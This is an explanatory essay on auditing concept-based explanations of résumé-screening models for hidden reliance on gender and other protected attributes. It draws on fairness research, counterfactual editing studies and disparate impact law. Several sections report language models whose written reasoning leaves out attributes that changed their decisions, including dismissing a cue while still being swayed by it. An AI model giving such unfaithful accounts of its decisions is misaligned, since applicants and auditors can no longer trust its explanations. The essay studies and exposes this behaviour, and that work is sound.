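The ordinary bottleneck reduced bias amplification by about 6% compared with the unrestricted network. Keeping just the highest concept scores for each picture and setting the rest to zero helped a little more. Adversarial training trains a second model to predict gender from the first model's output, and trains the first model to make that prediction less accurate. The best bottleneck combined both methods and cut amplification by 28%. But adversarial training alone cut it by 17% in the unrestricted network,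 which means much of the improvement didn't depend on concepts. Adversarial training also requires gender labels, which a company may not have.

Tong and colleagues also tried deleting gendered concepts. They found candidates by training the bottleneck to predict gender and by asking a language model which concepts seemed biased. The concepts most associated with men included "a necktie" and "a football", but also "clay" and "a mat". Removing the biased concepts and retraining the model did not make it fairer. They suspect that the model learned to get the same information about gender from the remaining scores. Setting the deleted concepts to zero without retraining lowered amplification by at most 0.5 percentage points.

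This is the closest published test of what would happen if the résumé company deleted the gendered rows from a restricted model. The explanation would look cleaner, but the model could be just as biased. However, the test used images, and its measures differ too much from the admissions study's to compare the results directly. The results probably differ partly because the rubric mostly recorded facts such as grades, whereas CLIP's scores measure how similar a picture is to a phrase and can include much of what CLIP encodes about the person.

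### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes two theories of discrimination in American employment law. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. Once a claimant identifies such a practice, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

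If a model's output changes when only the applicant's gender changes, that raises the question of disparate treatment, although the employer may not know this is happening. Isley and colleagues argue that rubric features protect strongly against disparate treatment but less well against disparate impact. For example, if women do more public service, a model trained on scores biased against women can learn to give public service too little weight. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly warns that the choice of concepts carries cultural and social assumptions that may disadvantage some groups, even though bottlenecks give stronger guarantees of faithfulness than explanations fitted afterwards.

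The résumé company could restrict its model to five concepts and include "continuous employment" because it screens out mothers. The table would describe the model accurately and give a claimant a specific practice to challenge. The claimant might also be able to point to a less discriminatory vocabulary that predicts job performance equally well. A misleading surrogate, by contrast, can make disparate treatment look like disparate impact at most.

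A company now has more to gain from that confusion. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts, but federal agencies have been retreating from it. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring are inconsistent with the law. In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The employment statute hasn't changed, so private claimants and state regulators can still rely on it. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case is heading to the Supreme Court, which may soon clarify the position.

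### When "the model uses only these concepts" is true

The statement is true if any two texts with the same true values for the listed concepts always get the same output. In symbols, let $c^*(x)$ be the true concept values of text $x$ and $h(x)$ the model's output. Then the condition is

$$c^*(x) = c^*(x') \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h(x')$$

For this to hold, the model has to compute its decision from the concept scores alone. Telling a language model to consider only certain criteria doesn't ensure that it will. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a language model scoring freelancers showed no significant demographic effect on average, but weighted the same characteristics differently for different groups. A separate final layer with fixed weights prevents such differences in weighting, provided there is no side channel.

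Each score must also depend only on the concept it names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models to rate Japanese résumés from 1 to 10, changing only the applicant's name. Female names raised ratings by an average of 0.16 points, and ratings for "cultural fit" by 0.14. If a restricted model gave cultural fit a weight of 0.5, a woman's name would add about 0.07 to her score, even though the name is not an input to the final layer. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. A company should therefore remove names from résumés before scoring them, and check for other signals of gender.

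Training can also put extra information into the scores. When Koh and colleagues trained the scorer and the final layer together, the model could alter its concepts to improve its predictions. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that standard training rewards a model for encoding each concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole input. They add a penalty that pushes

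$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

towards zero, where $Z_j$ is the model's internal score for concept $j$, $C_j$ is the true concept and $X$ is the input. At zero, someone who already knows the true concept learns nothing more about the text from the score. The guarantee is only as good as the concept labels, which may themselves be biased.

Finally, "these concepts" has to mean every concept the model uses, not just those shown in the explanation. For one of Tong and colleagues' photographs, 332 concepts contributed to the correct prediction, "frying". The top 25 included a stove, a kitchen and an oven, and would have made a sensible explanation, but when Tong and colleagues recalculated the prediction from those 25 alone, it changed to "cooking".

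## How can a vocabulary be built to expose reliance?

Someone who wants to hide a model's reliance on gender can start from a list of respectable concepts. Someone who wants to find it should start from the attributes that the law protects and work out how each could show up in the text. For the résumé company's model, the procedure would look like this:

1. Name the protected attributes and their likely cues. First names, pronouns, single-sex organisations and maternity leave can all signal gender. Graduation dates suggest age, and volunteering at a mosque or a church suggests religion.
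2. Generate more candidates from the résumés themselves, because nobody will think of every cue.
3. Write two versions of each résumé that differ only in the candidate concept.
4. Run both versions through the model and measure how much its output changes, over many résumés.
5. Compare this with the change that the explanation predicts for the same edits.

For the five-row table, the predicted change is the sum over the rows of each concept's weight times the change in its score. If editing names and pronouns changes the model's output by clearly more than this, the vocabulary should include gender, explicitly labeled, with the measured effect next to it.

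### Generating candidates and editing the text

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated most of this procedure in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They looked for concepts that change a language model's decision but that the model doesn't cite as a justification in its written reasoning. That reasoning has no fixed vocabulary, but it can leave out gender just as a concept table can. They call any systematic effect a "bias", whether or not it is unfair.

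Their program sorted the inputs for a task into ten clusters of similar texts and took three from each. A language model read these 30 texts, but not the tested model's answers, and proposed concepts that might affect the decision. The prompt asked what a malicious or biased person might respond to without admitting it, and drew attention to protected attributes. This makes a list without gender much less likely than the nearly opposite approach of Sun and colleagues, who asked which concepts go with each class.

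For each concept, the language model also wrote one instruction for adding it to a text and one for removing it. A second model carried out the edits. For "Spanish language ability", it added the words "Fluent in Spanish" to one version of a résumé and removed any mention of Spanish from the other. A third model then rated a sample of the pairs, and the program kept a concept only if at least 75% of its pairs differed in that concept and little else.

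This check removed 235 of 556 candidates, including one for age. To make applicants look older, the editing model had given them jobs going back twenty years, which also gave them more experience. Dropping the concept was reasonable, since nobody could have said which change mattered. But a procedure designed to expose reliance can also leave a protected attribute out of its results, and the gap isn't evidence that the models ignore age.

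### Deciding whether an effect is real

The tested models answered yes or no. A pair of versions is informative about the direction of an effect only if the two decisions differ. McNemar's test therefore compares the number of applicants accepted only with the concept, $b$, with the number accepted only without it, $c$:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $\Delta$ is the effect size, the difference between the two acceptance rates. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, 60 applicants are accepted only with the concept and 30 only without it. Then $\Delta$ is 3 percentage points and $\chi^2$ is 10. If the model ignored the concept, a $\chi^2$ this large would occur about 0.16% of the time.

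That would be convincing for a single concept, but testing 80 concepts at the usual 5% threshold should produce about four false alarms even if the model uses none of the concepts. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of concepts, here to about 0.06%, and the example no longer meets it. The correction makes false alarms rare, but a longer list makes each effect harder to establish. An auditor who already suspects gender should therefore test it separately, before starting a broad search.

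Arcuschin and colleagues began with 200 inputs per concept and doubled the number at each stage. They required stronger evidence in the early stages and dropped concepts that had little chance of becoming significant. Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third.

The program also dropped a concept before any testing if a model cited it in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. Later, it dropped a concept if the model cited it in more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision had changed. The remaining concepts had a significant effect, but the models mostly left them out of their reasoning.

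### What the search found

They tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table gives the range of significant effects in percentage points.

| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336 résumés) | 2.8 to 5.1, in five models | 2.7 to 5.1, in five models | Spanish: 4.0, in one model |
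| Loans (2,500 synthetic applications) | 1.5 to 2.8, in five models | 2.0 to 6.0, in two models | Religion: 3.7, in one model; good English: 2.1 to 4.8, in three; formal tone: 3.3 to 4.4, in two |
| University admissions (1,500 synthetic applications) | 2.6 to 6.0, in three models | 2.6 to 5.8, in four models | None |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minority applicants. An auditor who tested only for harm to women would have missed every one of these cases of reliance on gender. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring task used only one job, in software engineering, so the direction of the effects could differ for other occupations.

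Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applicants when a sentence in the application gave them a minority religion instead of a majority one. When changing the religion changed the decision, religion appeared among the model's stated reasons only 12.4% of the time. In one such pair, those reasons described the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The applicant in that pair was named Miguel Garcia and described as Hindu in one version, so the unusual combination of name and religion may partly explain the change.

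The effects are small, averaging 3.4 points, and 17 of the 52 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Those intervals are probably too wide, because they come from a formula for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing. Still, the smallest effects need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

A test with known answers gives some reassurance. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one of the Gemma models to favour or reject loan applicants on the basis of 20 concepts, either secretly or openly. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But for the secret biases, the instruction was always to approve or reject, a far stronger bias than 3 points.

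### How the wording changes the result

The hiring search tested gender in six different wordings. Some edits swapped pronouns, some changed first names (such as "Neil" to "Neila"), and others added a word such as "male" before a job title. These are the results for four of the models, in points in favour of women:

| Concept as worded | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | QwQ-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
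| Favours male: gender (version 1) | 5.0 | Mentioned | n.s. | 2.8 |
| Favours male: gender (version 2) | n.s. | 3.0 | n.s. | 5.1 |
| Favours male: gender (version 3) | n.s. | 2.8 | n.s. | Mentioned |
| Favours male: gender identity | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | 3.2 |
| Favours female: gender | n.s. | 2.9 | 3.7 | Mentioned |
| Favours female: gender identity | n.s. | n.s. | 3.1 | 2.8 |

An auditor who used only version 2 would have cleared the Gemma model, and one who used only version 1 would have cleared QwQ-32B. A provider allowed to choose the wording could pick the version that clears its model.

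The empty cells are also easy to misread. "n.s." normally means "not significant", but here it also covers concepts that nobody proposed in that model's run, and the table doesn't separate the two. "Mentioned" is ambiguous too, because it includes concepts that the program dropped before testing. Overall, 47% of the results without a reported effect were dropped before testing, so nobody knows whether those concepts affected the decisions.

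Even the same concept wording can give different results when the edits are generated again. Arcuschin and colleagues had the editing model rewrite the hiring pairs three times for each of nine concepts, and ran every set through the smaller Gemma model. For one gender concept, women's advantage was 2.0 points with two sets of edits and 0.2 with the third. The direction of the effect stayed the same for all nine concepts, and most estimates varied by less than a point, but a one-point difference is large for an effect of only two or three points.

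A different problem is that the rule about mentions counts a concept as mentioned even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background in loan decisions and added that it had no bearing on the outcome. A model that ended every response with "I have ignored gender" would never show a hidden gender bias, however much gender affected its decisions. An auditor should therefore first measure the effect of each concept in the table, whether or not the model mentions it, and then check whether the explanation gives the effect's size and direction correctly.

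A vocabulary that exposes hidden reliance in one task may need rebuilding for the next. Good English affected loan decisions, but the model rarely mentioned it. In a follow-up hiring test, good English had an effect of 21.5 points and the model cited it in 79% of responses.

A concept can expose an effect without making clear what the model is responding to. Spanish could affect a hiring model's decisions as a skill or as a sign of ethnicity. To separate the two, Arcuschin and colleagues also tested French, German and Mandarin, with 200 résumés for each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German had little effect. Mandarin had a large effect in one model. This suggests that ethnicity plays some part, but none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models didn't include QwQ-32B, where the Spanish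 effect first appeared.

### Comparing effects with explanations

*Walk the Talk?* gives an example of a model whose explanations omit an attribute that affected its choices. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

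*Walk the Talk?* turns this comparison into two measures. The first is the causal effect of a concept $C$ on the answers to a question $x$:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'$ contains the alternative values of the concept, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question after an edit from value $c$ to $c'$, and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. If an edit changes a model's probabilities for two answers from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show which answer became more likely.

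The second measure is the share of explanations, for both the original and edited questions, that imply the concept influenced the answer. A model's faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across the concepts in a question. It is high when the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

The main test used 30 deliberately ambiguous questions from a benchmark for social bias, with 50 answers to each version of a question. Average faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is unreliable. The GPT-4o and Claude models date from May and June 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older, so the scores may not hold for current models.

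One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The models had to answer who was "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" as an option.

| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
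| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected them most. It almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, but when the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often picked the man who was asking for help. The mention of wealth seems to have made the model more cautious, probably because of safety training, so this effect doesn't mean that the model considered poor people incompetent. In its explanations, it attributed the caution only to the question's ambiguity.

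Swapping the men's wealth produced a different result. Both GPT models became more likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one, the opposite of the usual stereotype, and GPT-3.5's probability of picking him more than doubled. Removing an attribute and swapping it therefore test different things. On résumés, removing gender could show that a model behaves differently when it knows an applicant's gender, but only a swap shows whether it treats men and women differently. An auditor should report the two effects separately.

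A high average faithfulness score over all concepts is also weak evidence that an explanation is accurate about a protected attribute. GPT-3.5 had the highest average, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the influence of safety training.

### Can explanation methods recover a known effect?

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tested explanations on artificial texts whose causal structure they had defined. They wrote rules for how concepts affect one another, drew concept values from those rules, and had GPT-4o write a text to match. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, carried the change through the rules, and had GPT-4o write a new text with the same structure and fictional author. The difference in a model's output between the two texts is the effect that an explanation should recover.

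In the CV data, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change those too. The resulting effect combines reliance on gender with reliance on its proxies.

One study tested eight explanation methods on five models, using CVs, interviews with nurses about violence at work, and descriptions of symptoms. It measured, among other things, how often an explanation correctly identified which of two changes would have the larger effect on the output. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best method searched a set of existing texts for a similar one with a different value of the concept, then compared the model's outputs for the two texts. It was right 74% of the time, while having a language model edit the text was right only 49% of the time.

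That is weaker evidence than it seems against the methods of Arcuschin and colleagues and *Walk the Talk?*, which both depend on edits by a language model. The editing model had to predict how a change in one concept would affect the others, and an auditor who wants to hold everything else fixed doesn't need that prediction. In earlier research on restaurant reviews, where people wrote the reference edits, language-model edits did better than matching. Which method looks best therefore depends on which counterfactual is treated as correct.

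Including a protected attribute in the vocabulary didn't guarantee that an explanation would reveal its importance. For GPT-4o's ratings of CVs, the three concepts with the largest true effects were work experience, education and race. Race was available to both the best matching method and the edits. But the top three were education, work experience and age for the matching method, and education, work experience and socioeconomic background for the edits.

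Toker and colleagues also measured how sensitive each model was to demographic changes, by summing the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. Only the first three models in the table had been trained on the artificial data.

| Model | Gender, CVs | Race, CVs | Age, CVs | Gender, violence | Race, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.432 | 0.715 | 0.613 | 1.192 | 0.350 |
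| T5 | 0.398 | 0.742 | 0.513 | 0.743 | 0.421 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.503 | 1.314 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.283 | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.227 | 0.224 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.355 | 0.594 | 0.724 |

They conclude that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to be. The table only partly supports this, since GPT-4o is the only proprietary model and was the most sensitive of the five to race in the violence data. The lower figures for Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o also have a simpler explanation, which is that the other three models had learned from data in which demographic attributes affected the right answer.

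### Scoring a protected attribute in text

Auditors who have only a model's past decisions can't run edited texts through it, but they can still add a row for gender or race to a surrogate once they have scored the attribute in each text. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) tested how well simple detectors trained on a language model's embeddings, including concept activation vectors and concept bottlenecks, can do this scoring.

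Detectors trained on biographies easily detected gender in other short biographies, with an $F_1$ of 0.91 for the activation vectors and 0.92 for the bottleneck. Detectors trained on other kinds of text scored only 0.45 and 0.11. Overall, the methods detected gender and religion better than race and disability. They did worst on African American English in tweets, where $F_1$ was at most 0.08, but those detectors had learned to spot mentions of race, not dialect. A concept called "race" can therefore miss a cue to race, such as dialect, that the model might use.

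A 2026 follow-up, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer's *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, found that more complicated detectors usually didn't help. A simple linear detector was slightly better on average, although the complicated ones did better on some datasets and language models. The dataset mattered much more. On a scale where 1 is perfect, linear detectors scored close to 1.00 on biographies for almost every language model, but between 0.08 and 0.31 on a collection of hate speech. The labels may be part of the reason, since the gender labels for the biographies came from pronouns, while the hate-speech labels relied on annotators who often disagreed.

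An auditor who applies a ready-made gender detector to résumés could therefore get very inaccurate scores. Even misreading the gender of one applicant in ten can shift most of gender's weight onto its proxies, as the example of misread gender showed. The auditor should first check the detector on résumés from applicants whose gender is known.

### How a vocabulary can accuse an innocent model

Measurement error in the other concepts has the opposite effect and can make a model appear to rely on a protected attribute that it ignores. Suppose a model uses only "team sport", $P$, and ignores gender, so $s = P$. As in the earlier example, $P$ has a correlation of 0.6 with gender, and both have a variance of 1. An auditor fits a surrogate with both concepts and knows every applicant's gender, but scores $P$ with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in the scores reflects real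 differences in $P$ and the rest is random noise.

If $\rho$ is the correlation and $r$ the reliability, least squares gives gender a weight of

$$w_A = \frac{\rho(1-r)}{1-r\rho^2} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.36} \approx 0.24$$

The surrogate gives "team sport" a weight of 0.60 instead of 1. With gender coded as +1 and −1, it gives a man 0.48 points more than a woman with the same "team sport" score. In the real model, changing only an applicant's gender has no effect.

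This happens because the noisy score leaves out part of $P$, and gender helps predict that part. If a man and a woman have the same noisy score, the man's true value is higher on average.

| Reliability of the "team sport" score | Weight on gender |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0 (the same as leaving the concept out) | 0.60 |

Someone who wanted to accuse the company unfairly could include gender in the vocabulary and leave out "team sport", or score it carelessly. An honest auditor could do the same by accident, because gender is much easier to record accurately than a concept like "clear writing". A gender weight in a surrogate is therefore a reason to test the model with edited résumés, but it shouldn't count as proof of reliance. If well-made edits don't change the model's output, the weight probably came from the vocabulary.

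### Cues that survive redaction, and a gap that the test created

The list of cues needs to go well beyond names. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a section about community work, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none. Every résumé listed English as the only language, because earlier research had attributed most of what anonymised résumés still reveal to declared languages.

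Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the cues were faint. An audit that used only explicit cues would therefore have found no difference between the models. The results also show that deleting a few fields doesn't hide an applicant's background. But a model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it in a decision.

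To test decisions, Chen and Xiao had the models compare pairs of résumés in both orders. When the models had to choose a winner, they mostly picked the candidate shown first. They also favored résumés with the extra section, especially when it contained no ethnic cues. In a comparison with Anglo applicants, the forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, meaning one group was chosen 39% as often as the other. That would normally suggest severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared.

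Individual scores also suggest that the gap was an artefact of the test. Any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. If a model scores two candidates equally but has to choose one, an arbitrary way of breaking ties can look like a strong preference.

Allowing ties could also hide bias in how the model breaks them. A company with one vacancy and several equally good applicants has to choose someone. If it leaves that choice to a model that consistently breaks ties against one group, people in that group would lose out on jobs. An auditor should therefore find out how the company uses the model's output and test the model in the same format, with each pair in both orders.

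## What can an auditor test in a vocabulary that someone else chose?

An auditor who can run edited résumés through a model can measure its reliance on gender directly, but many auditors have only records of the model's past outputs. For example, ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, with data from a public records request to a county that used the score. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents an audit designed for this situation, and parts of that audit also work on concept vocabularies.

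Four tests need only records. The table lists them roughly in order of the access they require.

| Test | What the auditor needs for each résumé |
|---|---|
| Do the surrogate's errors correlate with gender? | Gender, the model's score and the surrogate's score |
| How much weight do gender-related concepts carry together? | Gender and the concept scores, plus the published weights |
| What happens if gender joins the vocabulary? | Gender, the concept scores and the model's score |
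| How unusual is the vocabulary? | The full text and the model's score |

These tests are mainly for surrogates. A concept bottleneck's table reproduces the model's output exactly, so the auditor has no errors to examine, and adding gender to the regression changes nothing. For a bottleneck, the auditor has to rely mostly on the second test and the leakage check described earlier.

### Do the errors correlate with gender?

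For each résumé, the auditor subtracts the surrogate's score from the model's score to get the surrogate's error. If the vocabulary captures everything related to gender that the model uses, the average error should be about the same for men and women, so the auditor calculates the correlation between the errors and gender.

In the constructed example, the model adds experience and gender, and the vocabulary contains experience and $k$ proxies. The errors are the part of gender that the proxies fail to predict, so

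$$\text{corr}(\text{error}, A) = \sqrt{1 - 0.6kw}$$

where $w$ is the weight on each proxy and $0.6kw$ is the share of the variance in gender that the proxies reproduce. With one proxy the correlation is 0.80. It falls to 0.51 with five, 0.39 with ten and 0.29 with twenty, because a richer set of proxies leaves less of gender in the errors. The test is therefore weakest against the vocabularies that hide gender best.

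A correlation of 0.29 is still easy to detect. An auditor would need about 90 résumés for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance threshold, compared with about 10 for a correlation of 0.80. Real models are noisier. If formatting and other quirks add unrelated variance of 0.5 to the model's scores, the correlation with twenty proxies drops to 0.11, and the auditor needs nearly 700 résumés.

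The error test can distinguish the two companies that earlier submitted the same table with the same fidelity. The first company's model gives men a bonus, so its surrogate's errors correlate with gender. The second company's model uses only experience and the proxies, so its surrogate's errors are noise and have zero correlation with gender.

A positive result means that the vocabulary lacks something related to gender, which could be gender itself or an innocent concept, such as public service in the earlier example.

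A provider can also defeat the test by adjusting the weights, with little loss of fit. With twenty proxies, the first company could raise the weight on each from 0.077 to 0.083. The average error would then be the same for men and women, and $R^2$ would fall only from 0.959 to 0.956. With a single proxy, the same change would cut $R^2$ from 0.68 to 0.11, so it works only with a rich vocabulary. The auditor can prevent it by asking for the concept scores and refitting the weights by least squares.

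### Adding up the concepts that predict gender

Tan and colleagues point out that removing race or gender from a model's inputs can make its bias harder to detect, because the bias spreads across all the correlated features. It spreads the same way in a surrogate with twenty proxies, so the auditor has to add up the proxies' weights.

The auditor uses half of the résumés to find the concepts that predict gender, with a cut-off fixed in advance. On the other half, the auditor multiplies each of these concepts' values by its weight, adds up the results for each résumé, and measures how much the total varies across résumés. The auditor uses separate halves because, in a long vocabulary, some concepts will correlate with gender by chance.

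| Number of proxies ($k$) | Correlation of errors with gender | Weight on each proxy | Weight on the group | Group's share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 48% |

The weight on the group is the weight the proxies would get if the auditor combined them into one concept with a variance of 1, the same scale as experience. With twenty proxies, this weight is 0.96, compared with 1 for experience, so a reader who saw this row would not conclude that experience decides nearly everything.

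Grouping gets stronger as the error test gets weaker. The gender term in the model has a variance of 1, which the surrogate splits between the proxies and the errors. In every row of the table, the square of the error correlation and the square of the group's weight therefore add up to 1. A provider who adds proxies to shrink the errors increases the group's weight.

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure one trait in several ways. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that entering several measures of the same thing into one regression can substantially reduce the effect of each. Combining them into one measure works much better. In their example, four measures that each correlate at 0.60 with a trait correlate at 0.83 with it when combined. The résumé proxies also each correlate at 0.60 with gender, and twenty of them combined reach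 0.96.

The auditor has some discretion over the cut-off, such as whether to include a concept with a correlation of 0.1 in the group. To avoid this choice, the auditor can multiply the weight of every concept in the vocabulary by the difference between men's and women's average scores on that concept. Men score 1.2 points higher on each proxy, so each proxy contributes about 0.09 points, and twenty proxies contribute 1.84 points. Experience contributes nothing. Positive and negative contributions can cancel out, so the auditor should report them separately as well as in total.

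Neither version shows why the group matters. The second company's model ignores gender itself, but its proxies have the same weights as the first company's, so they produce the same results. Some of the grouped concepts may also be relevant to the job. If the group is heavily weighted, the explanation depends largely on concepts related to gender, and the auditor has a reason to ask the company to justify each of them.

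### Adding gender and refitting

The auditor adds a column for gender and refits the regression to find out whether the proxies matter apart from gender. For the first company, gender gets a weight of 1 and the weight of every proxy drops to 0. For the second, gender gets a weight of 0 and the proxies keep their weights.

Tan and colleagues deliberately include protected attributes when they fit a simple model to a black box's scores. They checked the method on two scores whose inputs were known. One was a published formula for estimating whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. They applied the formula to 126,457 stops and fitted their model to the resulting scores using 40 features. The model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features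 0.

The other score came from the Chicago police, who released 16 features and said their model used only eight. The fitted model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. This is good evidence that refitting doesn't show reliance that isn't there when the features are accurately recorded columns. Concepts scored from text are less reliable, and the auditor should check them first, because scoring errors can distort the weight on gender in either direction.

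Refitting also can't rule out a gender gap in a black box's scores, even if the fitted model gives gender no weight. The second company's model gives gender a weight of 0 and still scores men 1.84 points higher on average, because it rewards concepts that are more common among men. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that an auditor can also use a finding of no weight to determine whether the black box is biased without using gender as an input.

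An auditor who knows each person's actual outcome can fit one model to the scores and another, with the same features, to the outcomes, then compare the two. Tan and colleagues did this for COMPAS, using whether people reoffended as the outcome. Compared with the model of outcomes, COMPAS appeared to overstate risk for African Americans and women and understate it for white people and men. Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect historical discrimination. For résumés, the outcome would be job performance, which a company usually observes only for the people it hired.

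### Comparing the vocabulary with many others

The tests so far examine a vocabulary on its own. An auditor may also want to know whether most reasonable methods would have produced a list without gender.

Statisticians have a method for a similar problem. A researcher testing a hypothesis has to decide which data to exclude, how to measure each variable and which model to fit, and can usually defend several answers. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes running every reasonable combination of these choices and plotting the results in order of size. A combination is reasonable if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another.

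One analysis applied this method to a well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure femininity, gave 1,728 reasonable combinations. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 combinations supported the original finding. Someone who saw just one of those 37 could not have known how unusual it was.

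In a concept-based explanation, each vocabulary is one combination of choices. Aïvodji and colleagues apply a similar idea to surrogates, proposing to measure the risk of fairwashing by the range of unfairness among those with high fidelity. A wide range means the provider had plenty of room to choose one that makes the model look fairer.

To draw the comparison vocabularies, the auditor could use four generators:

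- a language model asked which concepts go with each decision, as Sun and colleagues did;
- a language model shown the texts that the current surrogate gets wrong, following Ludan and colleagues;
- topics taken from the résumés themselves, following Bhan and colleagues;
- a prompt that starts from protected attributes, similar to the one Arcuschin and colleagues used.

Five wordings of the prompt for each generator and ten runs of each wording give 200 lists. Every list should be the same length as the company's and go through the same filters and scorer. The auditor should write down these rules before looking at any results, and count near-identical lists only once. If each list has 20 concepts and there are 1,000 résumés, the scorer has to produce up to 4 million scores, but overlap between the lists will reduce this number.

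The auditor then fits a surrogate with each list and records its $R^2$ and the joint weight on concepts that openly refer to gender, such as "mentions a women's organisation". Someone who doesn't know which list is the company's should decide which concepts count as openly referring to gender. If the company's surrogate puts no weight on these concepts and only 6 of the 200 others do the same, the company's vocabulary is unusual.

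The answer depends heavily on which lists are in the pool. Suppose 3% of the lists taken from résumés lack an openly gendered concept, compared with 80% of those from a prompt about what makes a good candidate. The company's list looks suspicious next to the first set and ordinary next to the second. In an even mixture, about 42% of lists would lack such a concept, but that figure mostly reflects how many lists the auditor took from each source. The auditor should therefore report the result for each generator separately. Ten runs of the same prompt also don't provide ten independent judgments, so the company's rank shouldn't be treated as a significance test.

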